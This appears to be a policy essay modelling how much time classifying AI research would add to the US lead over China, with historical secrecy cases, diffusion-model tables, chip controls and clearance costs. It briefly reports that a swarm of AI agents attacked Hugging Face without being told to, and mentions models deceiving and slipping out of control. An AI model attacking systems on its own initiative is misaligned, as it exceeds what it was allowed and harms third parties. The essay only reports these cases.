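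James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he did not know a mathematical operation that would make it work. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers, which is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. GCHQ did not disclose the work to the public until December 1997.

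Outsiders reinvented public-key cryptography before GCHQ disclosed its work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in November 1976, and by April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had essentially the same cipher as Cocks. GCHQ had the idea to itself for almost seven years and the cipher for less than three and a half.

Ellis's problem of finding a cipher went unsolved at GCHQ for nearly four years, until Cocks solved it in an evening, by his own account. Outside the agency, the MIT group found a cipher about five months after Diffie and Hellman published the problem. Restricting the problem to cleared staff kept it from foreign mathematicians, but also from people like Cocks who could solve it.

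The second secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 its designers knew of *differential cryptanalysis*, an attack in which the code-breaker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the cipher changes those differences. Some changes are more common than others, and the pattern reveals information about the key. IBM built DES to resist the attack but did not explain how. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because disclosure would have weakened an American advantage over other countries.

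The attack stayed secret for 16 years, until Eli Biham and Shamir published it in 1990. Yet for most of that time, anyone could read the full specification of DES, including the unexplained tables of numbers that made it resistant to the attack.

The most likely reason is that few outsiders were looking. Hardly any academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and much of the research that followed Diffie and Hellman's paper was on public-key cryptography. The secret also held for at most sixteen years, and possibly less, because publication shows only when academics found the attack. A foreign intelligence agency could have discovered it in 1980, for example, and would have had strong reasons not to disclose it.

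Research on AI methods resembles the public-key case much more than the DES case. Thousands of people at competing labs work on the same few problems, and several groups were already working on reasoning before OpenAI announced o1. A secret about how to train a reasoning model should therefore not last long, unless it concerns something hardly anybody outside the lab has thought to study.

### Are AI lags unusually short?

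The usual comparison is between the four years it took to reproduce the atomic bomb and the four to eight months by which the best Chinese AI models trailed in 2026. The gap was also longer than AI's for the hydrogen bomb, multiple warheads and the cryptographic secrets, but not for satellites. The United States took 119 days to follow Sputnik with Explorer 1, less than the 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1.

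The American satellite came so quickly because the work was already well under way. Both governments had announced in the summer of 1955 that they would launch satellites, and the US Army had a suitable rocket before Sputnik flew. Explorer 1 weighed 14 kilograms and Sputnik 84, so the Americans had reached orbit but had not matched the Soviet rocket's power. Similarly, the first rivals of o1-preview matched it in mathematics but not in science.

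Much of the variation in the table comes from how far along the follower was when the leader succeeded. In 1945 the Soviet Union had a small laboratory and no uranium, and it took four years to catch up. The United States already had a rocket in 1957, and DeepSeek already had a training algorithm and a base model in progress in September 2024.

Comparing the two kinds of lag is also unfair because the bomb was a single enormous step, whereas AI companies release a somewhat better model every couple of months. A follower needs less time to make a small step than a large one. A six-month lag in AI therefore shows how soon rivals reproduce six months of progress, but little about how soon they would reproduce an advance as large as the bomb.

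The weapons programs were also state projects that sold nothing. A Chinese lab can distil an American model by training on its outputs, but Soviet engineers had no comparable access to an American bomb. Fallout was the nearest equivalent to a model's outputs, and it revealed much less. AI companies also buy their chips, data and cloud services on commercial markets, whereas the Soviet project had to create whole industries. Some of the difference between AI and the bomb therefore comes from selling the product. DES shows that a public product can still hide a secret, but using a cipher does not reveal its designers' reasoning.

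### Do advanced chips play the part of plutonium?

If fissile material did more than secrecy to delay the Soviet bomb, its counterpart in AI is probably the advanced chip. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips, and their manufacture is harder to reproduce than uranium mining was. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. A rival that stole every training method from an American lab would still need the chips, just as the Soviets needed plutonium to build a bomb from Fuchs's drawings.

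The timelines also support the comparison. The Soviet Union produced its own plutonium within four years of starting its crash programme. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and four years later Chinese labs were still smuggling Nvidia's chips or renting them abroad.

The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI fails here because a bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and a country with a tenth of that could not have built one, whereas a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can train a weaker model now or wait for the compute requirement to fall. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but far more slowly than the threefold yearly reduction in compute that Aschenbrenner's estimate implies for AI.

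Chips are also much easier to get than plutonium. Companies sell them by the million and customers in other countries can rent them over the internet, while no state sold plutonium for bombs.

The largest difference is that theft saves a rival more work in AI than in nuclear weapons. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, and a stolen design saves none of the work of producing it. A thief who copies a model's weights skips the training run and needs only enough chips to use the model. The need for chips therefore protects a lead against a rival who has learned the training method, but offers little protection against one who has the finished model.

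Groves's uranium monopoly is therefore a closer parallel to chip controls than plutonium is. It gave the United States control of an input that rivals badly needed, and it slowed them until they developed their own supply. Control of chips has already lasted longer, because building a chip factory is harder than finding uranium. But limiting a rival's chips slows it rather than stopping it, and may slow it very little when the advance is a new method that a lab can add to an existing model, as with DeepSeek's R1. Secrecy about methods matters most for such advances, but several labs are also likely to discover them independently.

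## How much time could classification add?

If classification halved what a rival learns from the leading American labs, a six-month lag would probably grow to eight or nine months in the first year. If it stopped only a quarter of that learning, the lag would grow to about seven months. Both estimates assume secrecy does not slow the American labs.

The estimates use the diffusion model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint by the economist Li Gan. They depend heavily on how much of a rival's progress comes from its own research, which nobody has measured.

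### How the gap changes

In this model the follower gains a + δG each month, from its own research and from diffusion, while the leader gains L. The gap G settles at a resting gap, where both move at the same speed:

G* = (L − a) / δ

If the gap starts at G₀, its distance from G* shrinks steadily, and after t months the gap is

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*) e^(−δt)

Halving δ doubles the resting gap, but it also doubles the time the gap takes to approach that level. Even very effective secrecy would take years to have its full effect.

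If the leader halts, L is zero and G* falls below zero, so the gap closes completely. Setting G(t) to zero gives a catch-up time of ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ. This is longer than the lag because the follower has less and less left to copy.

### Two rivals with the same lag

If we measure capability in months of the leader's progress, L = 1 and a gap of 6 means a lag of six months. Suppose two hypothetical rivals both stay six months behind. The *dependent rival* gets a fifth of its progress from its own research (a = 0.2), and the *self-reliant rival* gets three-fifths (a = 0.6). Since a + 6δ must equal 1, δ is 0.133 for the dependent rival and 0.067 for the self-reliant one.

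The two rivals have the same lag, but if the leader stopped, the dependent rival would need 12 months to catch up and the self-reliant rival would need 7.7 months.

They also respond differently to secrecy. The table shows the gap if a government permanently stops some share of the diffusion and the leader keeps its pace:

| Diffusion stopped | Dependent rival, after 12 months | Self-reliant rival, after 12 months | Resting gap for both |
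|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| A quarter | 7.4 | 6.9 | 8 |
| Half | 9.3 | 8.0 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | 11.9 | 9.3 | 24 |
| All | 15.6 | 10.8 | No limit |

With half the diffusion stopped, the gap to the dependent rival reaches only 8.0 after six months, though it is still rising toward 12. The gap to the self-reliant rival takes a year to reach 8.0.

Each further cut in diffusion adds more to the resting gap than the last cut of the same size. Stopping the first quarter of diffusion adds two months, while going from stopping half to stopping three-quarters adds twelve. This favours thorough secrecy over partial measures, at least for a government that can wait. Most of the extra gap appears late, and AI may have changed a great deal by then.

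Secrecy lengthens catch-up time sooner than it widens the gap. If secrecy halves diffusion and the leader then halts immediately, the dependent rival needs 16.5 months to catch up instead of 12, because it copies more slowly from the first day. If the leader halts a year later, the rival needs 21 months. The self-reliant rival needs 8.6 and 11 months in the same two cases, up from 7.7. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China to gain more time to manage AI's risks. If managing those risks means pausing development, catch-up time is a better measure of secrecy's benefit than the gap.

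### How large a slowdown would cancel the gain?

Classification also restricts the leader's own researchers, so L could fall. Suppose it stops a share c of the diffusion. The gap then stays where it was if the leader's new pace equals what the follower still gains, a + (1 − c)δG₀. The old pace was a + δG₀, so the leader can afford to lose cδG₀. As a share of its old pace, this is

break-even slowdown = share of diffusion stopped × diffusion's share of the follower's progress

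If classification stops half the diffusion, the break-even slowdown is 40% against the dependent rival (0.5 × 0.8) and 20% against the self-reliant one (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader slows by that much from the start, the gap stays at 6.

Aschenbrenner thought security was worth slowing to 90% of full speed. By this formula, that slowdown is worthwhile if secrecy stops more than an eighth of the diffusion to the dependent rival, or more than a quarter of the diffusion to the self-reliant one. If secrecy stopped half the diffusion, the slowdown would reduce the gap after a year from 9.3 to 8.5 for the dependent rival and from 8.0 to 7.0 for the self-reliant one.

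Published lags could make classification look more useful than it is. Suppose the leader is ahead by what used to be six months of its own progress. If it slows by 40% and the capability gap stays the same, that progress now takes it ten months. Evaluators would eventually measure a ten-month lag, and officials might credit secrecy with adding four months even though the leader was no further ahead in capability.

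If the leader planned to halt later, it would still have gained something, because the dependent rival would need 16.5 months instead of 12 to close the same gap. The break-even slowdown is therefore higher when measured by catch-up time, at 55% for the dependent rival and 23% for the self-reliant one.

If the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the resting gap is negative and the follower eventually overtakes, however much the leader keeps secret. The dependent rival overtakes if the leader slows by more than 80%, but the self-reliant rival overtakes if the leader slows by more than 40%.

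### How much of a rival's progress comes from the leader?

AI Futures Project's August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Gan infers from these figures that diffusion supplies between 58% and 94% of the follower's progress.

If s is diffusion's share of the follower's progress, the formulas for lag and catch-up time combine into

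catch-up time / lag = −ln(1 − s) / s

If the catch-up time is 12 months, the share is 94% with a lag of four months, 80% with six months and 58% with eight months.

The lag is at least based on measurements, but the catch-up time is a judgment by AI Futures Project, which had spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals in its post and called them tentative. The inference is also partly circular. The group expected China to take longer than the lag because it believed that much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan's calculation expresses this belief as a percentage but is not a test of it.

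For a six-month lag, the assumed catch-up time makes a large difference:

| Assumed catch-up time | Diffusion's share of progress | Gap after 12 months if secrecy halves diffusion | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27% | 7.4 | 14% |
| 8 months | 45% | 8.2 | 23% |
| 9 months | 58% | 8.7 | 29% |
| 12 months | 80% | 9.3 | 40% |
| 18 months | 94% | 9.7 | 47% |

Gan acknowledges this weakness, calling the share "model-implied" and asking for empirical measurements. Gan, the preprint's only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output himself. The formulas used here are simple enough to verify by hand, so the assumptions are the bigger concern.

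Comparing the labs' compute gives one estimate of the share without assuming a catch-up time. In Gan's full model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months. The leader therefore had half its present compute six months ago, and a follower that did all its own research would need that much now to stay six months behind. If the follower has a fraction r of the leader's compute, its own research supplies a share √(2r) of the progress it needs, and the rest has to come from diffusion.

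A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would get 45% of its progress from its own research and 55% from diffusion. With a twentieth, it would get 68% from diffusion. For diffusion to supply 81%, as in Gan's main calibration, the rival's own research would have to be as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems low for the strongest Chinese labs, though it may be closer for the smaller ones.

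The six-month doubling time is an assumption, which Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), calls a fast case rather than an estimate. It matches one year of spending growth at Anthropic, which was among the fastest-growing labs. Slower growth would raise diffusion's share somewhat. With a one-year doubling time, the share would be 62% for a rival with a tenth of the compute.

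Another approach gives a lower share for diffusion. It assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, the product grows twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for ln 4 / ln 12, or 56%, of that progress. A rival whose compute grew equally fast would make 56% of the leader's progress without improving its methods. Diffusion could then account for at most the other 44%, and less if the rival made some of the efficiency gains itself.

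The answers differ because progress in Gan's model depends on how much compute a lab has, while in the other calculation it depends on how fast that compute grows. Neither approach is clearly right. Together they suggest that roughly 40–70% of a leading Chinese lab's progress comes from diffusion, which puts Gan's central figure on the high side.

Public leaderboards provide only weak evidence. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied ratings from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Developers improved more in the categories where they trailed their competitors, as they would if they were copying the leaders. But diminishing returns could produce the same pattern, because a developer can usually improve a weak skill more easily than a strong one. The paper also found no evidence that a developer's next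 model tended to be stronger when its rivals' best models were stronger. This is slight evidence against a large δ, but the data are observational and users' votes are a crude measure of capability.

### How much of the diffusion could classification stop?

The δ in the model covers every route by which a rival learns from the leader, but classification would not stop distillation of models on sale or the spread of anything already public. Nobody knows how δ divides among the routes, but suppose, as an illustration, that distillation accounts for half of the diffusion and public knowledge for half of the rest. Perfect secrecy about methods would then stop only a quarter of the diffusion. After a year the gap would be 7.4 to the dependent rival and 6.9 to the self-reliant one, and it would never exceed 8. A slowdown of 20% would cancel the gain against the dependent rival, and one of 10% would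 cancel it against the self-reliant one.

With the same split, classifying the methods and withholding the models would together stop three-quarters of the diffusion. The gap would be 11.9 or 9.3 after a year and would keep growing towards 24. Most of the time gained would come from withholding the models, which a government could do without classifying any research.

The model probably overstates what either policy would achieve in its first year, because it treats diffusion as slowing on the day the policy starts. Rivals would still have the papers, open weights and model outputs they had already collected. Some of these would stay useful for a long time, like the published idea that took about a year and a half to reach Kimi K3.

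The model also assumes that the follower's own research stays fixed. A lab that can no longer copy may move researchers and chips from copying to invention, which would raise *a*. It may also switch to distilling models from companies not covered by the restrictions, as Moonshot reportedly did when American safeguards tightened. Either response would reduce the time that classification adds.

### How do chip export controls compare?

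Export controls on chips work on a different part of the model. They leave the rival free to learn from the leader but reduce the compute for its own research, which lowers a. The table compares halving each source of progress for a year, with the leader's pace unchanged. The catch-up times assume that the leader halts at the end of the year and the restrictions stay in force:

| Policy | Dependent rival: gap | Dependent rival: catch-up time | Self-reliant rival: gap | Self-reliant rival: catch-up time |
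|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0 | 12 months | 6.0 | 8 months |
| Halve diffusion | 9.3 | 21 months | 8.0 | 11 months |
| Halve own research | 6.6 | 17 months | 8.5 | 16 months |
| Halve both | 10.1 | 31 months | 10.9 | 24 months |

Cutting diffusion delays the dependent rival more than cutting its own research does, and the reverse is true for the self-reliant rival. Gan shows that the same small percentage cut to either diffusion or the rival's own research lengthens the catch-up time equally when the catch-up time is twice the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, a 10% cut to either one adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is only 7.7 months, a 10% cut to the rival's own research still adds about 0.6 months, but a 10% cut to diffusion adds less than 0.2 months.

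The catch-up time is twice the lag only if diffusion supplies about 80% of the rival's progress. If diffusion supplies less than that, cutting the rival's own research by a given percentage adds more catch-up time than cutting diffusion by the same percentage. This favours chip controls over classification if the true share is between 40% and 70%.

But even a 10% cut in a rival's own research is hard to achieve. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a 10% cut in speed requires taking away 19% of the rival's compute. A 25% cut requires taking away 44%, and a 50% cut requires 75%. Rivals that can smuggle chips or rent them abroad will lose less compute than the rules are meant to take away.

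Gan also simulated both kinds of policy in the full model, in which compute grows and AI speeds up research. The baseline catch-up time was 12 months. Halving diffusion raised it to 14.9 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raised it to 13.5, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raised it to 13.3. Halving diffusion adds less time here than in the simple model (2.9 months instead of 4.4) because the follower's own research accelerates while it is catching up. The simulation leaves out the policies' cost and feasibility, so it can't show which one is the better choice overall.

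Chip controls have the advantage of not restricting how American researchers work. They may also reduce diffusion, because a rival needs compute to train on outputs it has collected or to use a method it has learned.

Distillation, in turn, weakens chip controls. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, a former Alibaba engineer explains that a Chinese team can get an American model's answer to a difficult question once, then reuse it to train its own systems. The article quotes no official figure for the effect, and it adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Restricting both chips and outputs would therefore work better than restricting either alone.

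### When would classification add a lot?

Classification would be most valuable if Chinese labs are as dependent as Gan's calibration implies. Some Chinese researchers have worried about this dependence. According to Reuters, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that trained an Alibaba model on answers from o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

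Preventing the theft of model weights could matter more than any gradual change in δ. A rival that steals the leader's best model closes the gap at once, if it has the chips to run the model. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so a race to superhuman AI could end with China obtaining it just after the United States does. The group suggests that going slower while improving security might leave the United States further ahead.

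A single theft of today's AI would help a rival only temporarily. If the rival gained no other advantage, the model implies that a year later it would again be 4.8 months behind if it was dependent, or 3.3 months if it was self-reliant. But if the stolen AI could do AI research, the rival could use it to raise its own a and might never fall that far behind again. This is the kind of weight theft that Aschenbrenner most wanted to prevent.

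Secrecy also becomes more valuable if the leader speeds up. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that leading companies can run more of the best AIs to accelerate their own research, and that the gains, then "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", would probably grow within a few years. If those gains raised the leader's pace by half while the dependent rival's own research stayed the same, the resting gap, measured in months of progress at the leader's earlier pace, would be 9.75 without classification and 19.5 if classification halved diffusion. Secrecy would then add almost ten months instead of six.

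This argument requires the leader to keep its best models to itself. If it sells them, the rival can use them for research too.

### When would it add little?

Most of the conditions for a large gain in time are missing if a government classifies training methods and changes nothing else. The leading labs already hide most of their methods, so classification could only stop the remaining leaks, and rivals could still distil the models on sale.

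Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can offset a tenfold compute gap. If he is right, that also suggests classification would add little time, because rivals with far less compute would gain little from the methods it kept secret. And if classification stopped American companies from learning from each other, the leader could progress more slowly even if every researcher worked as productively as before.

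If a rival with a tenth of the compute really stays a steady distance behind, something must make up for its slower research, and diffusion is an obvious candidate. But much of that diffusion could be distillation, which classifying methods would not stop. Ho considers distillation the most compelling explanation for how labs with less compute keep up.

The gain could be small for a rival between the two examples. Suppose half of its progress comes from its own research, and classification stops a quarter of the diffusion. After a year, the gap would be 7.1 months if the leader kept its pace, but 6.2 months if the leader slowed by 10%. In the slower case, classification would have added about a week.

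## What could the extra months be used for, and what would they cost?

### How much capability is a month worth?

The length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months according to scaling01, and every seven according to Fist and colleagues, who give a doubling time of five months for cybersecurity. For each lag, the table shows the ratio of the leader's task length to the follower's. A six-month lag could grow to roughly nine months over a year if classification halved diffusion. The last column shows the ratios if research has sped up.

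| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

At the four-month doubling rate, when a follower's model can do a day's work, a leader six months ahead has a model that can do almost three days' work, and a leader nine months ahead has one that can do almost five. It is harder to say what this lead is worth to a country. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage at the frontier would turn into military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

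An extra month would be worth more if AI did much of the research. In the scenario behind *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes 15 months and the second half only three, because better models speed up research and compute keeps growing. A month near the end brings about 14 times as much progress as a month at the start. The scenario also puts three-quarters of the risk of catastrophe in the last three months. These numbers are assumptions, some taken from the AI Futures Project.

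It is unclear how much AI has sped up research so far. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports, partly from the company's own data, that AI already speeds up the company's development work, though no model can yet design and build its successor alone. Fist and colleagues accept that AI research is becoming more automated but doubt that anyone knows how much this speeds up progress in capabilities.

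Public scores up to June 2026 show little acceleration. The frontier on the ECI rose from 150 points in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's long-run figure of 14. But those scores predate the period Amodei was describing.

### Time for safety work

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, which left researchers little to study. He thinks they now have plenty to study, and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants time for testing and for interpretability,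 the study of what happens inside a model.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is far shorter. Both men are giving their own judgment, since nobody knows how long alignment will take. But even one year is twice a six-month lag, and classification might add only one to three months in its first year.

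The leader must also slow down to gain time for safety work. A lab that stays six months ahead by working at full speed has no more time to study each model than its pursuer does. In early 2025, Amodei proposed making this trade by using export controls to hold a two-year lead over China and devoting part of that lead to safeguards, as Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reported.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving up some of its lead by postponing the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. UA.News' *A six-week pause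 and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

The delay gives the rest of the world much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. A waiting period before a developer may use each new model for AI research would gain more time. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Lifland's group projects that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which would gain about two weeks if the company always kept to it.

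Moving compute from capability research to customers and safety work is a much harsher measure that might gain a year. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes this, with a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

Domestic competition makes any of this difficult. The lead among American labs has changed hands about every seven weeks, so a lab that slows down alone soon falls behind. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A government could slow all the labs at once, but classification alone is not designed to do that. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he does not want to lose the lead over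 China, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

Slowing down may shrink that lead less than he fears. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation halves it. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to learn from and, AI Futures Project adds, less worth stealing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one. He argues that this matters more than a few months of research, because compute can do more of the work of researchers as AI improves. His argument is weaker if export controls fail.

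The timing of a slowdown matters too. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a waiting period makes the leader safer but increases the danger to the world if the follower keeps racing. It slows the leader most near the end, when safety work is most urgent and the follower can catch up by building a highly capable but less safe AI.

A rival might sabotage the leading project to avoid being outpaced. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would respond this way to an opponent's bid for AI dominance, first by hacking the project and in the extreme by attacking its data centres. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and warns that a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would provoke sabotage. Classification makes targets harder to find, but a rival that cannot see how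 close the leader is to dominance may attack on a guess. A longer lead gives the rival more reason and more time to attack.

### Time to repair software

80,000 Hours expects any dangerous capability of an American model to appear in a Chinese one about six months later. Defenders can use the leading model to repair software during those months, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

However, a fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Microsoft issued a fix for the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack on 14 March 2017. The attack began 59 days later and still hit more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed. Two extra months would therefore do a lot to protect browsers and cloud services, which update quickly, but rather little to protect hospital equipment or factory controls.

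WannaCry also shows how secrecy can delay repairs. The NSA had reportedly known about the Windows flaw for more than five years and used it for spying. Microsoft could fix the flaw only after the agency lost control of its tool for exploiting it. An intelligence agency with a secret model that finds hundreds of flaws would be tempted to keep them secret for the same reason, on a larger scale.

Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations because it was free to choose them. If the government had classified the model's abilities, every engineer who used it would have needed a clearance. Volunteers write much of the software that companies depend on, and many of them are foreigners who could not get a clearance.

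### Time to negotiate

Fist and colleagues want a longer lead partly because it would give the United States more leverage in talks with China. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a more specific reason. If both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader must discover this and restart before the follower catches up, so the catch-up time limits how long the leader has to respond.

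Chips keep accumulating during the pause, and the follower could use them to catch up faster if it broke the agreement. In the paper's example, its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. That is also the time available to respond to cheating, and once it drops below 6.9 months, in month 19, inspections frequent enough to deter cheating become too expensive. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which leaves too little time to respond from the start. A policy that lengthens the catch-up time could therefore make an agreement last longer. The paper's dates depend on invented values for what each country wants, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not forecasts.

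Classification would lengthen the catch-up time but make inspection harder. Inspectors would have to count chips and audit training runs in buildings that foreigners cannot legally enter. The paper cites earlier work arguing that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten security.

China may also see a policy of secrecy as a bid for dominance. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed pacing, the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to keep a "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. A Chinese negotiator could make the same charge against classification, with better reason.

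Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in the interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly after an AI accident that kills people, but says that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not yet exist. On that view, extra months would help only if somebody used them to build that technology, which Fist and colleagues also recommend.

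Smaller agreements don't need such technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The United States obtained this hotline with the lead it already had.

### Clearances and staff

Getting a Top Secret clearance can take longer than a rival needs to catch up. In late 2024, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants, took an average of about 249 days for a new Top Secret case and 138 for a Secret one, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The agency has since worked on its backlog, so the wait may now be shorter. At the late-2024 pace, a researcher who applied for a Top Secret clearance in January would start classified work in September. A rival six months behind would by then have passed January's frontier.

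A government could let existing staff keep working while it vetted them, but new staff would still have to wait. If a lab doubles in size every year and each recruit waits eight months, the share of its people waiting at any moment is

1 − 2^(−8/12) ≈ 37%

If research slowed in proportion, this would cancel nearly all of the gain from halving diffusion to a rival that relies heavily on it, and would outweigh the gain if the rival were self-reliant. The real loss would be smaller, because interim clearances come sooner than full ones and recruits could do unclassified work while they wait.

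Many researchers could not get a clearance, since ordinarily only American citizens may hold one. The think tank MacroPolo looked at where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 had taken their first degrees. Of those ranked in the top fifth and working at American institutions, 38% had studied in China and 37% in the United States, so 63% had a foreign first degree. That figure covers universities as well as companies, and some of these people have become citizens, so it overstates the share that classification would exclude. But a lab that lost even a third of its best researchers would probably slow by more than the 10% that Aschenbrenner was willing to accept for security.

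Some of those excluded would go to work for rivals. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more of them now stay there. This happened with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who lost his clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

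The Manhattan Project avoided this problem by clearing foreigners quickly. Enrico Fermi built the first reactor in 1942 as an Italian citizen, while Italy was at war with the United States. But the project also quickly cleared Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

### Compartments and outside scrutiny

Classified projects also divide their staff into compartments, so that each person learns only what the job requires. At first, the young soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos did not know what they were calculating, and they finished three problems in nine months. By Richard Feynman's account, after he got permission to tell them, they found better ways to work and finished nine problems in three months. One anecdote cannot show how much compartments would slow an AI lab, but AI research also depends on people knowing about each other's work, so that they can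 notice when a colleague's failed experiment explains their own.

Classification would make it harder for outsiders to check what a lab was doing, and they can check very little now. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for its six-week delay, and that nobody outside will see the day training starts. Amodei proposes to remedy this by giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Under classification, those evaluators would need clearances and could report their findings only to other cleared people.

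The public might not hear about accidents either. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He could cite the attack because OpenAI and outside investigators had published what happened. American rules forbid officials to classify information to hide mistakes, but outsiders can rarely tell when this happens. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a fatal bomber crash after the government argued that the report contained military secrets. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and no secret equipment.

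### Should safety research be secret too?

The most serious harm could come from classifying AI safety research. A rival will reach a dangerous capability some months after the leader, whether or not it has the leader's safety methods. If those methods are secret, the rival is more likely to lose control of its model, and the damage will spread to other countries. A government that withholds safety research to protect its citizens may therefore put them in more danger.

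A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each country has a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a new safety method would halve it. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens is

1 − (1 − leader's risk) × (1 − follower's risk)

The combined risk is 36% if neither lab uses the safety method, 28% if only the leader does, and 19% if both do. Sharing the method therefore cuts the risk to the leader's citizens by 9 percentage points, slightly more than the 8 points gained when the leader adopted it. Even if sharing tightened the race and made the leader more careless, the leader would be worse off only if its own risk rose back above 20%.

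*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a more elaborate example, in which the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's speed. If both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7%. If the follower instead carries on to the most advanced AI with its weaker safety methods, the chance is 79%. The 7% figure assumes that the danger ends once one country completes the most advanced AI, because that country can then protect everybody, perhaps by defending against the other's AI. Without that assumption, the leader's own caution achieves very little.

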